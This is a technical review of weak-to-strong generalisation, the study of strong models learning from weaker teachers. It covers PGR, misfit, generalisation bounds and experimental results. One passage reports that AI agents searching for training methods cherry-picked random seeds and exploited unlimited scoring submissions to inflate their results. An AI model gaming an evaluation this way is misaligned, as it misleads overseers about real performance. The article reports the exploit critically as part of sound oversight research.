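# Generalisation bounds and observed performance in weak-to-strong learning

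## What is trained, what is bounded, and how the two are compared

In weak-to-strong learning, a capable model learns a task from labels produced by a less capable model. Some of those labels are wrong, yet the capable model often becomes more accurate than the model that produced them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Learning theorists have since proved results about when the capable model should outperform the less capable one, and by how much.

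### The procedure and its measurements

A researcher first fits a small pretrained model, the weak teacher, to examples with true labels. The teacher then labels a fresh set of examples, and these are the weak labels. The examples have to be fresh because a model can partly memorise its training set, and its labels there would overstate its ability. Finally, the researcher trains a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone.

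For comparison, the researcher also trains a second copy of the large model on true labels. This copy, called the strong ceiling, represents what the large model can do on the task with correct supervision. Despite the name, no theorem prevents a student from outperforming it. Later work has kept this setup. For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same models and the same score.

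That score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Each word stands for that model's performance against true labels. If the teacher has 60% accuracy, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, then PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

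The theorems mostly concern a simpler quantity, the gain, which is the teacher's true error (its error against the true labels) minus the student's. In the example the gain is 10 percentage points. PGR also depends on the ceiling, so the same gain would be a PGR of 100% with a ceiling of 70%, and of 25% with a ceiling of 100%. When the ceiling is barely better than the teacher, PGR is mostly measurement noise. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, a one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by 50 points. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, computes PGR from ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so its values are not directly comparable with PGRs computed from accuracy.

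The last measurement is the misfit, the disagreement between the trained student and its teacher. In classification, it is the share of inputs on which the two give different labels. In regression, where the outputs are numbers, it is usually the average squared difference between them. Measuring misfit requires only unlabelled inputs and the two models, which makes it attractive as a basis for predictions.

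### From training data to new data

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on a model's error on new data, given stated assumptions. Such a limit is easy to get for a single classifier fixed before the data are drawn. Its errors on 10,000 random examples are like heads in tosses of a biased coin, so its error rate on those examples will be close to its long-run rate.

This argument fails for a trained classifier, because the training algorithm picks the classifier after looking at the examples and picks it for its low error on them. The classical solution is uniform convergence, which guarantees that, with high probability, every classifier in the class simultaneously has a training error close to its error on new data. The guarantee therefore covers whichever classifier the algorithm picks.

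Whether a class has this property depends on how many labellings it can fit, which complexity measures quantify. The oldest of these measures is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some member of the class reproduces the labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. For example, classifiers on the number line that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold can give the left point 0 and the right point 1. The VC dimension is 2 for intervals, 3 for straight lines in the plane, and 4 for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. It often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives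 a family of sine waves with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

Their textbook also gives the corresponding sample size needed to bring the training error of every hypothesis in a class of VC dimension $d$ within $\varepsilon$ of its error on new data, with probability $1-\delta$. It is on the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times the data.

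Rademacher complexity is a finer measure because it depends on the data distribution as well as on the class. Attach a coin flip, $+1$ or $-1$, to each training input, find the classifier in the class that correlates best with these random labels, and average over many rounds of flips. A class that can fit pure noise perfectly has complexity 1, and a class that can hardly fit noise at all has complexity near 0. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in terms of this quantity. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* has the standard form for binary classification. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every classifier $h$ in the class $H$,

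$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \mathfrak{R}_m(H) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $R(h)$ is the error on new data, $\hat R(h)$ the error on the $m$ training examples, and $\mathfrak{R}_m(H)$ the Rademacher complexity.

The same chapter shows that $\mathfrak{R}_m(H)$ is at most $\sqrt{2\log \Pi/m}$, where $\Pi$ is the number of different labellings the class can give to $m$ points. Threshold classifiers can label 10,000 points in only 10,001 ways, so for them this term is at most 0.043. The last term is 0.012 at 95% confidence, so the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most about 5.5 percentage points, which is a useful bound. If a class can fit any labelling of the sample, as large neural networks nearly can, its complexity is 1 and the bound on its error is above 100%. Such a bound is called vacuous because it holds for any model.

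These worst-case bounds hold for every data distribution, including ones an adversary might construct. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if a class shatters a set of $2m$ points, then for any learning algorithm that sees $m$ examples, there is a distribution on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a perfect classifier. Learning with such a guarantee therefore needs some prior restriction on what the answer can look like.

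Realisability, a common form of prior knowledge, is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true target function. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split a trained model's error into an approximation error, which is the error of the best member of the class, and an estimation error, which is the additional error from training on a finite sample. The approximation error is zero under realisability, and uniform convergence bounds the estimation error.

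### From the weak labels to the truth

The formula above holds whether or not the labels are true. With weak labels, $\hat R(h)$ is the student's disagreement with its teacher on the training examples, and $R(h)$ is its disagreement with the teacher on new examples, which is the misfit. An ordinary generalisation bound applied to weak-to-strong learning therefore limits how badly the student imitates the teacher.

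Two gaps are easy to confuse here. The first is between performance on the training examples and on new examples, both measured against the weak labels. The second is between the weak labels and the truth. More data closes the first gap but not the second, and can even make the student less accurate. Burns and colleagues point out that with infinite training data, naively fitting the weak labels should make the student imitate its teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. This assumes that the student is flexible enough to copy the teacher. Such a student would do perfectly on the quantity that the ordinary bound controls but would be no more accurate than its teacher.

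In this failure, students learn the teacher's systematic errors, which carry over very well to new inputs, whereas in textbook overfitting a model memorises individual examples. Burns and colleagues saw students' accuracy against the true labels start to fall within a single pass over the data, before any example was repeated.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a small example in which the task is to tell positive documents from negative ones. The teacher labels a document positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and abstains on everything else. A bag-of-words student, which adds up one weight per word and ignores word order, can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. Its error on the weak labels is then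 zero, on both training data and new data, and its gain over the teacher is also zero. A linear classifier on top of a good pretrained representation (the vector of internal features that a pretrained model computes from each text) does improve on the same teacher. Both students train on the same labels, so a theory based only on the labels cannot distinguish between them.

Lang and colleagues argue, convincingly, that the older theory of learning with noisy labels does not fit weak-to-strong learning. That theory assumes random flips corrupt the true labels, so a good learner can average them out. A weak teacher, by contrast, is always right or always wrong on a given input, so there is no independent noise to average away. The same paper also works through an earlier bound, by Fu and colleagues, for this kind of rule-based supervision. On the inputs that the teacher labels, the bound limits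 the student's error to $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate. For a teacher with 30% error, that limit is 84%, so the bound is correct but does not show that a student could do better than 30%.

A theorem that does cross both gaps has visibly separate parts for them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for regression with squared error that, up to constants and with high probability,

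$$\text{err(student)} \le \text{err(teacher)} - \text{misfit} + O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) + O\!\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{1/4} + O\!\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $n$ is the number of weakly labelled examples and $C$ measures the complexity of the set of functions the student chooses from. The last two terms come from standard uniform convergence and vanish as $n$ grows. The term in $\varepsilon$ accounts for imperfect realisability, where $\varepsilon$ is the true error of the best function in the student's set. The remaining part, the teacher's error minus the misfit, connects the bound to the ground truth. It does not follow from sampling theory but from the assumption that the student's set is convex, meaning that averaging any two members in any proportion gives another member. Linear functions on a fixed representation form a convex set, but the functions that a whole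 neural network can compute as its weights vary generally do not, because one network of the same size usually cannot produce the average of two networks' outputs.

### What follows with no further assumption

Suppose a teacher has a 30% error rate on a binary task, and the student disagrees with it on 10% of inputs. The two make the same errors where they agree, and because there are only two labels, exactly one of them is right wherever they disagree. The student's error rate therefore depends on how often it is right when they disagree. It is 20% if the student is right every time and 40% if it is wrong every time. These limits follow from the triangle inequality, since the student's distance from the truth must lie between the difference and the sum of the teacher's distance from the truth and the student's distance from the teacher. With a ceiling error of 10%, the gap between teacher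 and ceiling is 20 points, so PGR can be anything from −50% to +50%.

| Share of disagreements in which the student is right | Student's true error | Gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −10 | −50% |
| 25% | 35% | −5 | −25% |
| 50% | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 75% | 25% | +5 | +25% |
| 100% | 20% | +10 | +50% |

In a formula, with $p$ for that share,

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} \times (2p - 1)$$

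This identity for binary classification holds for every teacher and student, whatever the data. It implies that the gain can never exceed the misfit. A student that copies its teacher exactly has zero misfit and therefore zero gain. Misfit makes a gain possible but does not guarantee one. For a given misfit, the gain depends only on $p$, and neither the sample size nor the VC dimension has any bearing on whether $p$ is above one half.

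The range is wider still under squared error, because the triangle inequality then applies to the square roots of the errors. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error can be anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.75. The theorem of Charikar and colleagues lowers the upper limit to 0.20 by assuming realisability, convexity and unlimited data.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows with a small example that unlabelled data cannot replace true labels, however cleverly it is used. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be independent coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$. The teacher outputs $2u + z + v$. The student can represent any combination of $u$ and $z$ but has no access to $v$, so its best fit to the teacher is $2u + z$, with a misfit of 1. Suppose the truth is either $\tfrac12 u + v$ or $-(\tfrac12 u + v)$. In the first case the teacher's squared error is 3.25 and the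 student's is 4.25, a gain of −1. In the second they are 11.25 and 8.25, a gain of +3. The inputs, the teacher's outputs, the student's outputs and the misfit are the same in both cases, as is the ceiling's true error. Any procedure that predicts the sign of the gain without true labels must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

The algebra behind the example shows where an assumption gets its grip. For a linear student of this kind,

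$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2\,\langle \text{truth}, \text{discarded part}\rangle$$

where the discarded part is whatever the student failed to absorb from the teacher's labels (here $v$), and the brackets stand for the average product of the two. If the student can represent the truth, that average product is zero and the gain equals the misfit. If it cannot, the product can have either sign. Measuring a few error rates on true labels does not settle the matter either: Li and Cai prove that the teacher's true error and the ceiling's true error together still leave the sign of the gain open, whenever the ceiling's error is above zero and below the teacher's.

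Every theory of the gain therefore needs an assumption that connects the student to the ground truth. This may be realisability, a property of the data that makes the teacher's mistakes hard to copy, or a fully specified model of how the data arise. The theories differ mainly in which assumption they make and how plausible it is for a real language model.

### What "predicts" can mean

Claims to predict the gain vary in strength. The most demanding is a prediction of its size, which can be compared with the measured gain. In binary classification this amounts to predicting $p$. The timing of the prediction also matters, because researchers can't measure the misfit until they have trained the student. They can therefore use a formula that includes the misfit to estimate how good a trained student is, but not to decide whether to train one.

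A theory may instead give only the sign of the gain, which is enough to decide whether to use the student or keep the teacher.

A bound may also give a ranking of teacher-student pairs. Charikar and colleagues suggest using their theorem to choose, from several possible teachers, the one whose true error minus misfit is smallest. A ranking can be right even if every number behind it is off. It matters whether pairs are ranked by gain or by the student's error, because the pair with the largest gain may not have the best student. The second of Li and Cai's worlds has another teacher, with outputs $-2u + z - v$, whose student has a gain of −1 and a true error of 4.25. The student with the gain of +3 has a true error of 8.25, and its gain is larger only because its teacher was much worse. A teacher's accuracy is not a dependable guide to its value to the student either. In a synthetic test by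 Li and Cai, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure.

The weakest claim is a valid upper limit on the student's error. It is correct as long as no measured student exceeds it, so even a limit of 100% is correct. If a teacher has 30% error and the student disagrees with it on 10% of inputs, 40% is a valid limit, and a measured student error of 20% is consistent with it. Such a limit shows that the student improves on the teacher only if it is below the teacher's 30%.

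## The performance gaps observed when language models learn from weaker ones

Burns and colleagues used pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family, which share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. This range let the researchers pair teachers with students that were slightly or vastly larger, which they did on three kinds of task.

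### Three kinds of task, three levels of recovery

The language benchmarks were 22 public datasets covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and inference between sentences. Burns and colleagues turned each into a yes-or-no task. For a multiple-choice question, for example, the model classifies one candidate answer as right or wrong. They balanced the two classes so that guessing gives 50% accuracy, and used the teacher's probabilities as weak labels, not just its yes-or-no answers. The student trained for two passes over the data, or fewer if its agreement with the weak labels on held-out examples stopped improving.

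Students almost always outperformed their teachers on these benchmarks. PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers. It rose with the size of both models and was often above 50% for the largest students. The paper's figures for the widest gap are not quite consistent. According to the introduction, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when it learns from a GPT-2-level teacher, but the results section gives a median of about 25% for the largest student with the smallest teacher. The lower figure is safer to use because it is identified as a median and an appendix puts the same quantity at around 20%.

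In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game as text and produced the best next move it could. Teacher and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the weak label was the teacher's most likely move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers, but could exceed 40% when the student was not much larger than its teacher. For a given teacher, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the trend on the benchmarks. Unlike a binary task, a chess position has many possible moves, so the two models can disagree and both be wrong. The identity that relates the gain to the misfit in binary tasks therefore does not hold for chess.

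The last task was reward modelling. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better. On the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when they were close in size to their supervisors. Of the three tasks, this one had the worst results and is the closest to the supervision problem that motivated the study.

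No remedy worked on every task. On chess, Burns and colleagues passed the labels through two models of intermediate size before training the largest student on them, which raised PGR, especially for large students. The same procedure helped only a little on the benchmarks and not at all on reward modelling. An extra round of next-word training on the conversations, without the preference labels, raised PGR on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 points. Because models from one family behaved differently on each task, a formula that predicts the gain from the two models' sizes alone cannot fit these results.

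### Copied errors

Agreement between student and teacher is one minus the misfit. Burns and colleagues found that, with ordinary training on the weak labels, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if the student copies some of the teacher's errors. If a teacher is right on 70% of inputs and its student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the teacher's errors on at least 10% of inputs, which is a third of the teacher's mistakes.

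Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. Overall agreement with the teacher fell with student size on all three tasks, and on the benchmarks it fell most on inputs where the teacher was wrong. The trend also appeared in cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the model's probabilities and not only on its final answers. This is hard to explain by capacity alone, because a larger network can fit more labellings, yet the larger students fitted the teacher's errors less well despite being trained on them.

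When the gap between the models is large, the student increasingly copies the weak labels as training goes on. Burns and colleagues measured the effect by using true labels to pick the best point in each training run, which nobody could do in a real application. At that point, PGR was higher than at the end of training by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 points on the benchmarks. Stopping according to the weak labels, which could be done in practice, recovered only about 5 of those 15 points. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from upper and lower bounds on the student's error, that the student should not train so long that it overfits the weak labels.

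The auxiliary confidence loss is the study's most successful remedy on the benchmarks. It replaces the teacher's label with a mixture of that label and the student's own current verdict:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the teacher's probability for "yes", and $\hat f(x)$ is 1 if the student's own probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value the researchers used for their largest students, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, which is close to the student's original 0.8. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the student learns mainly from the teacher at first, before its own predictions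 are strongly reinforced.

For the largest student and the smallest teacher, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It reduced the student's agreement with the teacher mainly where the teacher was wrong, and in a handful of cases the student matched the true labels more often than the labels it had trained on. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also uses outside information, because Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which is correct only because they had balanced the classes. They report that this mattered in only a few settings. Theorems such as that of Charikar and colleagues assume that the student minimises its disagreement with the teacher, but a student trained with this loss no longer does so.

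In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) swapped the roles of student and teacher in the usual loss so that the student could concentrate on the teacher's confident answers instead of matching its whole distribution. In most of their experimental settings, students trained with the swapped loss did better than those trained with the usual one.

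The student's improvement over its teacher depends heavily on how hard the teacher's errors are to copy. In one variant, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's answer to every prompt, as an opinion that the student could repeat. The teacher's accuracy and the student's pretrained knowledge were unchanged, but the average PGR with ordinary training fell to 0.002. The confidence loss raised it only to 0.046, with an uncertainty larger than that value.

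### Replications with open models

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student on 25 datasets. On four of them, all the models scored above 0.999, so there was almost no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21 but varied widely between them. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the earlier result, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models correspond to a region of the original experiments where the confidence loss had made little difference.

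A larger set of runs comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, who paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the original benchmarks. Averaged over the 180 runs, the accuracies were:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
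| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |

The student's average score is 3.3 points above the teacher's, and the ceiling is 7.1 points above the teacher's, so the averages give a PGR of about 46%. This is close to the original benchmark results, although these runs used different models with far smaller differences in size. All these runs used the confidence loss, as did EleutherAI's default set-up, so neither set of headline results measures plain training on weak labels.

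The average also looks better than it otherwise would because Goel and colleagues removed three of their original teachers. Students sometimes became less accurate after training on these teachers' labels. In those cases, the teacher was less accurate than the student had been before training. Removing them made sense for the study's purpose, but it excluded the failures that a theory of the gain also has to predict.

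Researchers at Anthropic obtained much lower figures on tasks they had designed to be hard to solve by shortcuts. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat teach Qwen3-4B-Base to judge chat responses, mathematical answers and computer code. Most of the established methods reached a PGR of around 0.2. On chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods, and the best result was 0.23. This task resembles reward modelling, so two groups using different models and data have found low recovery on human preferences.

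The same researchers then set AI agents to search for better training methods, and the agents reached 0.97 on chat preferences. This value isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them exploited this by cherry-picking random seeds. One of their best methods also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried a top method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved performance by half a point, which is within the noise.

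Pretraining seems to matter as much as size. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints from two open model families in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and found that students beat their teacher only when taken from later in pretraining.

Many of the theorems assume that the student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and trains only a linear final layer on the weak labels. Burns and colleagues saw qualitatively the same pattern with such students as with full training, but EleutherAI trained linear classifiers on a middle layer of Llama 3 8B and got poor results on many datasets, with some PGRs too low to fit on its graph. Part of the difficulty is that the true answer may not be a linear function of the representation. In Burns and colleagues' study, a linear layer trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy on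 a subset of the benchmarks, compared with 82% when the whole model was trained on them. Training the whole model on weak labels and then fitting a linear layer to true labels gave 78%. The weak labels had therefore improved the representation, an effect that theorems with a fixed representation don't cover.

### Similarity between teacher and student

Goel and colleagues asked why gains vary so much between tasks, and suggested that a student gains more from a teacher whose errors differ from its own. To test this they needed a measure of similarity that does not automatically rise with accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are independent. Their measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

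$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the two models agree on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers. Computing $\kappa$ requires some true labels, because the chance term depends on accuracy, but it does not require weak-to-strong training, as measuring the misfit does.

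Across the 180 runs, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. Goel and colleagues measured improvement from the student's own starting accuracy, not as its lead over the teacher. A student that starts out poor tends to differ more from its teacher and also has more to learn, so some correlation would arise even if complementary errors played no role. When they controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and starting student, the correlation dropped to −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. Similarity also depended mostly on the task and hardly on which models they paired, so the 180 runs provide less evidence than 180 independent runs would.

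Goel and colleagues' breakdown of the test questions is more informative for theory. The trained student was right on 71.9% of the questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, and on 42.2% of those that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong. They attribute the first figure to knowledge the student already had and the second to knowledge it took from the teacher. The second attribution is less certain, because some of the 42.2% may be due to chance. They also found that training on a different random half of the data flips about 11% of a model's predictions, and these flips are probably concentrated on borderline questions, where the teacher and ceiling model are also likely to differ.

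Combined with the average accuracies, these figures suggest that the student disagreed with its teacher on about 12% of questions and was right in roughly two thirds of those cases. This estimate is rough because averages over different tasks do not combine exactly. Still, a theory of the gain on these benchmarks has to explain why the share is about two thirds rather than one half or nine tenths.

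### Problems with the measurements

A small gap between teacher and ceiling makes PGR noisy, even in ordinary benchmark runs. If 11% of predictions flip between two runs on a 5,000-question test set, in random directions, accuracy changes by about half a point. With a gap of 7.1 points, that changes PGR by about 7 points, even before any error in the ceiling or teacher scores. PGR differences of a few points between methods on a single dataset therefore mean little unless researchers repeat the runs.

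PGR can also rank students in the opposite order to the gain. In an image experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to teach two newer models. The first reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the second reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The second student therefore had a lower PGR than the first (41.5% compared with 57.8%), even though it gained more accuracy (7.6 points compared with 4.1). A similar effect probably contributes to the downward trend on chess, where the students' accuracy levelled off with size.

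Neither PGR nor the gain accounts for the student's performance before fine-tuning. A student that already outperformed its teacher could have a positive PGR even if fine-tuning on the weak labels had no effect or made it worse. On chess, some students with very weak teachers ended up less accurate than the same model without fine-tuning.

Whether a student outperforms its teacher can depend on the loss used to compare them. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of questions and always gives its answer a probability of 0.7, while its student is right on 80% but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. The student's accuracy is 10 points higher, but its cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the true answer, is worse, at 0.93 against the teacher's 0.61. The confidence loss pushes students towards such extreme probabilities. A theorem about cross-entropy therefore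 does not directly predict accuracy, which is the measure used in most published PGRs.

Finally, the pretraining data may already contain the task. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that questions like those in SciQ, a science benchmark, appear in some form in their models' pretraining data. That data also included chess games between players of at least fair club strength. Weak labels may therefore only need to indicate which familiar task the researcher wants. The image experiment partly eases this concern, because its students had never seen a classification label during pretraining and still recovered about half of the gap, but it was one small experiment in which the students learned only a linear layer.

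### The regularities to explain

| Regularity | Source | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|
| Students usually outperform competent teachers on language benchmarks | Burns and colleagues; EleutherAI; Goel and colleagues | Firmly, across several model families, though the last study removed teachers that led to failures |
| Recovery is much lower on human preferences, at about 10% to 23% | Burns and colleagues; Wen and colleagues | Fairly firmly for standard methods: two groups, different models and data |
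| PGR rises with student size on benchmarks and falls with it on chess | Burns and colleagues | One model family, and on chess the choice of PGR may exaggerate the fall |
| Larger students copy fewer of the teacher's errors | Burns and colleagues | Consistent across tasks, but in one model family |
| With large gaps, true accuracy can fall while the student still trains on weak labels | Burns and colleagues | Clear on reward modelling and benchmarks; the size of the loss varies |
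| The confidence loss helps greatly with large gaps and little with small ones | Burns and colleagues; EleutherAI | The large effect comes from one study; the small-gap result has support from both |
| Students improve more when their errors differ from the teacher's | Goel and colleagues | Tentatively: a correlation that shrinks after controlling for accuracy |

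## Complexity bounds for large networks and why they are loose

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, even though a larger network can fit more labellings. Classical learning theory gives no reason to expect this, because its upper bounds on error become looser as a model grows, and for large networks they are too loose to exclude any error rate.

Take a bound with a complexity term of the form √(parameters / examples), which is roughly what the VC dimension gives. For a model with a billion parameters and 100,000 training examples,

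$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000}} = 100$$

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous by a wide margin. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 100 billion examples, or a model with only 1,000 parameters. The bound is still true, but it covers the worst classifier the architecture can represent, on the worst possible data. The model a researcher trains may generalise much better.

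### Networks that fit random labels

One possible explanation is that the parameter count exaggerates a network's flexibility. Training might reach only a small, simple subset of the functions the architecture can represent, in which case a better measure of complexity would give a small number. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, with random ones. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

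A small version of the Inception image network, with 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on the test images. With the true labels, it again reached 100% in training, but 85.8% on the test images. The gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 points with random labels and 14 with true labels, though only the labels had changed. A measure that depends only on the architecture and the images has the same value in both cases, so a valid bound based on it must allow for a 90-point gap even with the true labels. Rademacher complexity is such a measure, and here it must be close to 1.

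Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones, with the same training settings. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ features each. For 100,000 examples with 1,000 features each, that is 201,000 parameters.

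*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out why these results count against the hopeful explanation. If training could reach only simple classifiers, it would have failed on the random labels, and the training error would have been high. Regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated solutions) does not explain the good test accuracy either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off both techniques they had used on the small Inception network, its test accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 85.8%.

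They also randomised only some of the labels, which is closer to learning from an imperfect teacher. The networks still fitted every training label, right or wrong, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Large networks can therefore memorise wrong labels while still learning the pattern that remains in the data. A strong student almost certainly has the capacity to copy all its teacher's errors on the training set, so limited capacity cannot explain why it copies only some of them.

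### Measuring the weights instead of counting them

After these results, many theorists turned to measures that depend on the weights a network ends up with. A network may have a billion weights, but if training moves them only slightly from their starting values, it has used little of its flexibility. Norm-based bounds measure the size of the weights, or of their movement, and compare it with the margin, which is how far the score of the correct class exceeds that of the best wrong one. One typical bound has a complexity term of the order of

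$$\frac{B\,d\sqrt{h}}{\gamma\sqrt{m}}\;\times\;\prod_{k=1}^{d}\lVert W_k\rVert_2\;\times\;\text{distance from initialisation}$$

for a network with $d$ layers of width $h$ and $m$ training examples. Here $B$ is the largest length of an input, $\gamma$ is the margin, and $\lVert W_k\rVert_2$ is the most by which layer $k$ can stretch any vector. The distance is relative to the size of each layer's weights. Unlike a parameter count, this term can differ between two networks of the same shape, so it can in principle distinguish a network that has learned a pattern from one that has memorised noise.

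Such bounds usually remain loose partly because they multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a vector. This product grows exponentially with depth. If each of five layers can stretch a vector tenfold, the product is 100,000. Hardly any real input will lie in the most stretched direction at every layer, but the bound has to allow for one that does.

More troublingly, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that norm-based bounds can grow with the amount of training data while the test error falls. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units to recognise handwritten digits, and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples $m$ increased, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$. The weights moved further from their starting values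 and the layers stretched their inputs more, so the bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times the data would reduce the test error by a factor of about 2.7 and increase the bounds by a factor of about 4.8 or more.

An older VC bound for such a network, of order $dh/\sqrt{m}$, comes to about 20 with 65,536 examples. That value is also too large to be useful, but this bound does shrink as the data grow. The norm-based bounds behaved better when Nagarajan and Kolter trained with larger batches, so they do not always grow with the data. Still, a bound that rises while the network's performance improves cannot explain the improvement.

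### When uniform convergence fails for the models that training finds

Nagarajan and Kolter prove that bounds can remain loose even when the class is restricted further, to the classifiers that training produces on the data in question. Their simplest example is a linear classifier.

Each input has a few signal coordinates, which take opposite values for positive and negative examples, and many more noise coordinates than there are training examples. Training takes one gradient step from zero, so the classifier's weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$.

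The signal contributes 4 to the correct label's score on any input. On a training example, the noise adds about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. The noise in a new example adds almost nothing, because it is unrelated to the weights. The classifier is therefore right on training examples, with a score of about 36, and on nearly all new ones, with a score of about 4.

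If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and label unchanged, the score becomes about $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. Yet the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

Uniform convergence requires that, on all but a small fraction of datasets, every classifier in the class has nearly the same error on the dataset as on new data. That fails here, because a classifier with almost no true error has 100% error on an ordinary dataset. Excluding a few unlucky datasets doesn't help, because every classifier has its own bad dataset and the same datasets must be excluded for all of them. Even if every classifier that training produces has a test error below $\varepsilon$, uniform convergence can't give a guarantee better than $1-\varepsilon$.

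The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training error and true error in both directions. These bounds fail because the classifier's error on the reversed data is much higher than its true error. A gap in this direction is harmless because it makes the classifier look worse than it is. A one-sided bound might avoid this failure, but existing techniques bound both sides. Nagarajan and Kolter show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds, explained below, also become nearly vacuous in their examples.

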